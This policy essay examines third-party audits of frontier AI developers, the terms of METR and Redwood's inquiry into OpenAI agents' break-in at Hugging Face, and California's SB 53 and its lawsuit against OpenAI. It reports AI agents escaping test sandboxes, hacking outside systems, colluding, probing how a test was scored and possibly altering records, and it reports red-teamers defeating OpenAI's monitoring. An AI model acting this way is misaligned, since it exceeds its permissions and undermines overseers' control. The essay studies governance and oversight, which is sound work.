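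Developers have to judge whether their own products are too dangerous to sell. Even honest staff may feel pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a launch date, and may find it hard to question a view that all their colleagues share. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors could reduce such conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise.

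Developers can't publish all the evidence for their safety claims, because some of it would help someone steal a model or build a weapon. The public can rely on that confidential evidence only if a trusted outsider has examined it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to combine two approaches, letting developers design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they claim. It adds that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

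Voluntary audits also put careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer that pays for thorough checks and one that doesn't can make the same claim in a system card, and customers can't tell the difference. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both pledged to bring in outside evaluators, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). But the companies most likely to volunteer may not be the ones that most need checking, and companies can easily drop a pledge when competition gets tougher.

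Governments have often required outside checks only after a disaster. The United States made approval of new medicines mandatory after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Illinois has already acted on AI through SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators were working on such measures before July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and prompted an outside inquiry.

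### The case against

Giving auditors more access increases the risk of leaks. Model weights and training methods are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and a model without safeguards could be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. Auditors in other fields protect secrets by working on company premises or on monitored devices, and AI auditors could do the same. Technology that lets auditors test a model without seeing its weights is less mature. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

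Qualified auditors are scarce. Anthropic (2026) supports mandatory evaluation but admits that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. A law that required deep audits of every frontier developer now would probably produce many shallow audits. California plans to set standards for AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from the market, which should improve quality but could worsen the shortage at first.

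A favourable audit may also reassure people more than it should. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. With AI, a small update can also make a finding obsolete within days. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. An auditor who follows every procedure can therefore approve a dangerous model in good faith. Audit reports could reduce this risk by stating their assurance level and the changes that would invalidate them, though many readers will remember only that the model passed.

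Capture is the danger that auditors come to serve the companies they check. Even without bribes, auditors who want to be invited back, or who expect to work for a developer one day, may give the company the benefit of the doubt. METR's account suggests that careful evaluators feel this pressure too. A legal right of access would help, because auditors would no longer need the company's goodwill to do their work.

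Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. A bill now before Congress would require annual audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A $1 million annual audit would add about 0.3 percent to the spending of a company at that threshold, though staff time and delayed releases could cost considerably more. If the law covered small developers, the fees alone might keep some out of the market.

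These objections are strongest against an audit that certifies a model as safe. They are much weaker against one that checks whether a developer ran the tests it reported and followed the rules it published, because auditors can establish both from records and interviews. A law could require that kind of audit now and add judgements about safety as the methods improve.

### Who would pick the auditor and set the standard

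The bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It developed from the draft they released in June. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals that month.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The developer, but the largest must choose a licensed organisation | The developer, with random assignment as an option | The developer picks its annual auditor; technical assessors need CAISI certification |
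| Who sets the standard | Congress defines acceptable risk; the Commerce Department sets minimum rules and approves verifiers' methods | Government sets standards for evaluators, who form their own view of the risk | Common standards for audits; CAISI develops the methods for technical assessments |
| Who receives or publishes the findings | The developer publishes a redacted report; the government receives the largest developers' reports directly | The evaluator publishes a review | CAISI receives the technical findings |

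*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require two kinds of check. Developers with revenue above $50 million that meet the spending threshold would hire an outside auditor each year to determine whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. It would report to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad report from the government. The developer could still redact the public version.

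The bill's safety standard is vague. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. Two verifiers could weigh the same model's benefits and risks and disagree, and the developer could then hire the more lenient one. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved proved inadequately protected. But the bill would also give licensed verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove a reason to be strict.

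Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's flexibility, arguing that licensing verifiers is better than writing detailed technical standards into law because methods will change. He is right that a statute could not keep up with technical methods. But leaving private verifiers to interpret such a broad test also lets them decide how much risk society should accept, which is a political decision.

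Anthropic does the most to address lenient auditors. It suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers, particularly when the stakes are high, and that an industry fund could pay them. These are only options, and Anthropic's basic requirement is that a developer engage at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would publish a review of the company's latest risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the company freely, a much stronger right than the one in OpenAI's current contracts.

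Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Fathom, which promotes the licensed-verifier model, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that OpenAI's plan is the weakest of the three at separating developers from auditors, because developers would hire their own auditors. This criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI would also require periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, and developers would choose their auditors under the other two proposals as well.

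In September OpenAI backed the bill's requirement for outside verification, but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would also override state laws on auditing frontier developers, including Illinois's. OpenAI wants a single national framework, while Anthropic would accept one only if it were at least as strong as its own proposal. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker system, developers could face less checking than they do now.

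A modest change to the bill would deal with much of the problem of lenient auditors. The bill already has the Commerce Department license verifiers and collect registration fees from large developers. Congress could let the department set those fees high enough to pay the verifiers, and have it assign verifiers to companies at random.

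## Investigating a developer after an incident

Routine audits check the claims a developer chooses to make. After a serious incident, outsiders also need to know what happened, why, and whether the developer's explanation is true. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and the terms they negotiated largely determined what they could learn.

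### The terms at OpenAI

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), details the terms. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

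The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues estimated an entire limited audit would cost.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the system the agents used to communicate. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

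The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mark. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators also made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

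### What the agreement excluded

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training.

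The investigators found that the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they worked together. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine the role of the test, but they could not follow up this possible explanation because the investigation excluded training. A university investigating a researcher under Part 93 could not agree to such a limit, because it has to pursue evidence of further misconduct.

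The question about a wider pattern also soon proved important. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this. Investigators with permission to look for similar incidents might have found the hijacking before Reuters did.

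The agreed period of investigation was longer than the 7 to 13 July often given in news reports, but almost all the data came from that week. OpenAI has said that related behaviour began in training in May and that the agents' compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks that compromise is probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. He said this in a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

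### Too little time and too much to read

OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a selection can show what the attackers did, but not how many other agents stayed out of the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, this time using a simple search for agents that had used the main communication system. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to match each one to its transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The records still had gaps, and the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered some of them.

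Both return visits led to major revisions of the report. Cotra told the Times that the team didn't learn about the complex way the agents had organised themselves until its last day there. If OpenAI had limited the investigators to two days, they would have had to rely on a much smaller sample that the company had picked.

Even with six days, the investigators could not read most of the evidence. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading for a person. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also made up about 5 percent of the attackers.

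Wijk and colleagues describe this as a serious limitation. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected any. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have completed the inquiry in six days without AI.

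More time would have helped, and a second model from another company might have too. If two models with different training had summarised the same transcripts, the investigators could have concentrated on where the summaries differed. This would not have caught mistakes that both models made.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators. It covered the whole two months, but in less depth. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI admitted it learned of the break-in only about a week afterwards, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company. But OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and published less technical evidence than Hugging Face had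 in its report on the attack.

The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of much of what happened before and after the week the investigators studied.

OpenAI also made the safety claim that it had improved its monitoring of agents. According to METR, a METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, which is part of the system behind that claim. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, which they reported in October. The monitoring may still have been better than it was in July, but their results show why an inquiry should cover a company's fixes as well as the incident.

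### Was the inquiry independent?

The investigators said the exercise set "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". An OpenAI spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

There are good reasons for this praise. The investigators started work eight days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility and published four weeks later, far sooner than a court case would have finished. OpenAI staff answered questions during a busy period and shared the agents' raw reasoning, which companies usually keep private. The inquiry also showed that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers, as was widely believed.

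Some critics replied online that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut material from it and refuse to work with the same people again. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the argument that commercial secrets justify such tight control. She told the Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

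The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control for the inquiry to count as fully independent, but this is a reason to distrust the choice of questions more than the answers. The investigators published many unflattering details and were frank about their own methods, so their findings on the agents' behaviour deserve considerable weight. Their report is no basis for judging whether OpenAI had been negligent or had fixed the problem, because they were not allowed to investigate either question.

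### METR's proposal and the powers of air-accident investigators

METR had published its own proposal for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions. The first covers what the AI agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI inquiry closely matched ones on METR's list, but the seven included none of METR's questions about causes in training.

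To answer the full list of questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest inquiries it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI is easier to defend as a first stage, provided a fuller one follows.

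Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, want Congress to create an investigative body for AI modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose air-accident investigators don't need to negotiate for access. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that the only people to examine the Hugging Face incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

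| | METR's proposal | Inquiry at OpenAI | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The company's cooperation | OpenAI's consent | Legal authority |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request | Subpoenas; operators must preserve records |
| Witnesses | Staff interviews | Nine researchers | Can question employees |
| The system that failed | Investigators run every model involved | No access to the main model | Operators must preserve the wreckage |
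| Publication | Basic facts first, if a full inquiry would take months | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Investigators tell the public what happened |

Arnold and Llerena would limit the new body's powers. It could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and could investigate only that incident. The law could protect some confidential information, and a single agency would take the lead so that companies did not face several investigations at once. The body could hire outside experts such as METR. These limits would address many of the objections about secrecy and cost, but restricting the body to one incident might make it hard to look for a wider pattern.

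Existing authorities have some of these powers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could force the company to hand over documents, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But Arnold and Llerena argue that no federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise to work out the technical facts of an incident like this.

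An investigator with subpoena powers can obtain a model and its training records, but researchers still have no reliable way to work out why a model behaved as it did. Staff may also speak less freely to a government investigator than to a fellow researcher. These are reasons to have independent specialists analyse the evidence, but a public body should still secure it so that the company doesn't control it.

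### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR's next inquiry has broader terms. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

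The prospect of an outside inquiry had already helped Anthropic find a fourth incident. In July, the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set the scan had missed, which contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. This is a good reason to treat any company's first account of an incident as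 provisional, even when the company is trying to be open.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, despite having full access to its own models and data. METR may not find one either, but it can check whether Anthropic looked in the right places.

METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. On 5 December 2026, METR's homepage featured the OpenAI inquiry but no report on the Anthropic incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November, but the two sides may have extended the period.

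METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, shows that readers can be denied important evidence even when investigators have good access. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

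Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks. That defence is reasonable for a study of research methods but weaker for a report on an incident, because a description of what a model did wrong helps competitors much less. But an explanation of how training caused the behaviour could reveal valuable methods, so disputes over redactions are most likely on that question, which the OpenAI inquiry left out.

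### Clauses to secure before starting

The first clause should require the company to preserve the evidence, including logs, test environments and a working copy of every model involved. Investigators can renegotiate most other terms later, but they cannot recover deleted records. A company may have good reasons to lock a dangerous model away from its own staff, but it could still let investigators run the model on an isolated machine.

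The agreement should let investigators follow the evidence to other dates and incidents, and examine training, safeguards and the company's planned fixes. If the company insists on excluding something, the investigators should be free to say what was excluded and give the company's reason.

Investigators should also write the searches that select transcripts, and draw a random sample to check what the searches missed. They should choose whom to interview, and the company should release those people from confidentiality, as Anthropic has done. OpenAI's more recent agreements are weaker on this point. In November it announced four outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff one of them, Apollo Research, can speak to. Another, Transluce, will have access only to models, documents and researchers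 that OpenAI approves in advance.

Eight weeks is a sensible starting point for investigating a complex incident, but investigators should be able to extend it without the company's consent. Anthropic says METR can have the time it needs, but an extension "by mutual agreement" would allow the company to refuse. Investigators should also have the right to analyse the data with another developer's model, under the same security rules.

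The clause on publication needs the most careful wording. Anthropic had the right to veto an earlier METR review of one of its risk reports, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not use the veto or redact anything. A better clause would give the company a fixed period to request redactions and allow requests only for reasons listed in the agreement, such as security, privacy or trade secrets. The investigators would mark every redaction and say whether their conclusions depended on it. A government body with suitable security could read the full version and settle disagreements about redactions.

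The investigators' report should include as much of the underlying evidence as possible along with their verdict. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is immature and that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Without settled standards, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the investigators interpreted it sensibly.

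Investigators should take no fee from the company they are investigating and have no other significant business with it. Anthropic has appointed the consultancy Accenture to observe its work from the inside and will pay Accenture directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. An arrangement like this would be even harder to defend after an incident, because the investigator might have to conclude that a business partner had been careless.

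The investigators should be free to publish the terms of the inquiry and to say publicly if either side ends it early, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw.

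## Legal penalties for false or misleading safety statements

Auditors and outside investigators may show that a developer's safety claim was false, but only a regulator or a court can penalise the company for it. California has the most specific rule, in SB 53, and the most prominent lawsuit, which relies on much older laws.

### What California must prove under SB 53

Under the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA's collection, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. These cases are civil, so they would not lead to prison, and the attorney general would normally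 have to prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence.

Suppose a large developer reports in a system card that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, when the rate in its logs was 90 percent. The attorney general would first have to show that the statement concerns catastrophic risk. The definition covers three dangers if they could cause enough deaths or damage: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. A refusal rate for bioweapons requests would very probably qualify. A statement in a blog post or an interview with the chief executive could also violate the ban, which is not limited to system cards.

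The falsehood must also be material. SB 53 doesn't define the word, but in other areas of law it usually means important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. Anyone judging a model's safeguards would want to know whether its refusal rate is 98 percent or 90 percent. If attempts are independent, someone who asks the model ten times has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one answer at the higher rate and a 65 percent chance at the lower. Rounding 97.8 percent up to 98 would hardly matter.

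A statement can mislead even if every word is true. If the company presented an accurate figure for its public model as proof that it had the whole risk under control, the attorney general could argue that it had misled readers about less protected internal versions.

The company escapes liability if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company whose executives sincerely believed the 98 percent figure could still be liable if nobody had compared the figure with the logs. This makes SB 53 stricter with companies than the federal misconduct rules are with researchers, because carelessness alone is not misconduct under the federal rules. SB 53 does not specify whose good faith counts when a tester alters a figure and executives unknowingly publish it, or which side has to prove good faith.

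The attorney general may find it easier to penalise a large developer for other violations than for false statements. A large developer also faces a fine if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. The good-faith exception applies only to false statements. If a company promised in its framework to run a test and then skipped it, the attorney general would not have to show that anyone had misled the public.

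SB 53 has two enforcement gaps. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to all frontier developers, but its fine does not apply to those with revenue of $500 million or less. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require it to keep the test logs. Without the logs, the attorney general might be unable to prove that a published test result was false.

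### How the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, announced in July 2025 that he was expanding SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An Assembly committee approved a version with a maximum penalty of $10 million, but the maximum was down to $1 million by the time the committee considered the bill again on 11 September.

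*SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) attributes this and other changes to opponents' concerns. Legislators also added the good-faith exception, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened by tech industry lobbying.

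Together, the lower cap and higher threshold reduce the maximum fine, as a share of annual revenue, for a company that has just qualified as a large developer. That share was 10 percent in the earlier version ($10 million out of $100 million) and is 0.2 percent in the final version ($1 million out of $500 million).

The good-faith exception is easier to defend than the lower cap. Safety testing is an immature science, so even a careful company can publish a conclusion that later proves wrong. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its first explanation of why its models had broken into other organisations' systems. A law that punished every such error would discourage companies from explaining incidents until they were certain. The cut to $1 million has no comparable justification. The law already scales the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court could have imposed a small fine for a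 small offence under the higher cap.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The best-known allegations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies but cannot enforce the law.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project alleged that the model had reached the "high" threshold and that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to use the model's safety report to clarify when the safeguards were necessary.

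That reply may be correct, but OpenAI published the clarification in its report on the model in question. A company that can reinterpret its rules when it releases a product is less bound by them than the word "framework" suggests. OpenAI's concession could also help it in court, because a statement of compliance is easier to defend as reasonable if the rule was ambiguous.

The Midas Project made a second, apparently stronger set of allegations in September. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. It committed the company to assessing each new model in four areas (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in its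 system cards for three later releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). The Midas Project alleges at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This is at best a partial answer because, as The Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

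Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 would require it to publish a summary of its assessments under the framework and their results. If it never assigned them, it seems to have violated the framework. Either way, the attorney general could check most of the case by reading public documents, so it would be much easier to prove than an altered refusal rate. But no court has considered the allegations, and OpenAI could argue that its published evaluations contained the same information in another form.

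### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorneys general from other states had written to OpenAI on 4 August, arguing that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

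Bonta's case rests on two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for a case about the attack. The attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so it would count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), although it had opposed the law before it passed.

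The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its testing. OpenAI had assured them that it ran experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and in sandboxes (computing environments cut off from other systems) secure enough to stop the models from breaking out. The state alleges that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

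Some of OpenAI's own admissions support these allegations. The company has acknowledged that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It also says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, days later, which is difficult to reconcile with constant oversight. The state will still have to identify particular statements and show that they were likely to deceive people. OpenAI could reply that it had also warned the public for years about AI-powered cyberattacks.

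Many reports of the lawsuit cite a figure of 80, which comes from OpenAI telling the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is also not a count of false statements.

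California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* describes these changes as monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation. The two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would each pay separately.

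OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

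Other labs' failures would not excuse OpenAI if its statements were misleading, but they do raise the question of whether enforcement is consistent. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic too.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. Even if the state wins, the ruling might not establish that OpenAI misled anyone, because the nuisance claim doesn't depend on a false statement. A judge could find that the testing endangered the public and order changes without deciding whether the company had described the testing honestly. A settlement could also leave that question open.

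### New York, the European Union and general US law

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. The state's attorney general can sue large developers for failing to file required reports or for making false statements. The legislature had passed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. The obligations start on 1 January 2027, so the law has not yet been tested.

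The EU's AI Act allows far larger fines. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. The Commission can impose these fines if a provider intentionally or negligently breaks its obligations, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request from the Commission.

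The EU rule on misleading information protects the regulator rather than the public, so a false sentence in a launch announcement would not break it unless the company repeated the falsehood to the Commission or had also broken another obligation. But the Commission can ask for the underlying documents and evaluate the model itself, so it can formally question the company about a doubtful public claim, and the company must answer truthfully.

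US consumer law covers a wider range of statements. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. State consumer laws, such as the one in Bonta's case, often allow fines for a first deception.

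Securities law protects investors by banning materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. In most fraud cases, the government or the investor must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, which is harder than proving that a statement was unreasonable under SB 53. Investors who sue must also show that the falsehood cost them money, but an exaggerated claim about bioweapons safeguards could endanger the public without affecting the share price.

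| Law | False statements it covers | Financial penalty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Large developers' statements under the act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Information given to the Commission on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
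| California's Unfair Competition Law | Any business statement likely to deceive the public | Up to $2,500 per violation | Attorney general and some local prosecutors |
| Federal consumer law | Claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Usually none for a first deception | Federal Trade Commission |
| Federal securities law | Statements that matter to investors | Fines, repayment of gains and damages | Federal authorities and investors |

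### What the fines amount to

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and 26 minutes for one that earns $20 billion.

A company that considered only the money would gain from a false statement if the benefit exceeded the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With a fine of $1 million and a one-in-four chance of paying it, any false statement worth more than $250,000 would be profitable. Getting a major model to market a week earlier could easily be worth more than that. Companies also care about their reputations and their staff, so this calculation exaggerates how tempting a lie is, but the fine alone provides little deterrence.

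The penalties in California's lawsuit look even smaller at first. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would cost $200,000, or $400,000 if both defendants paid the full amount. At that rate, it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

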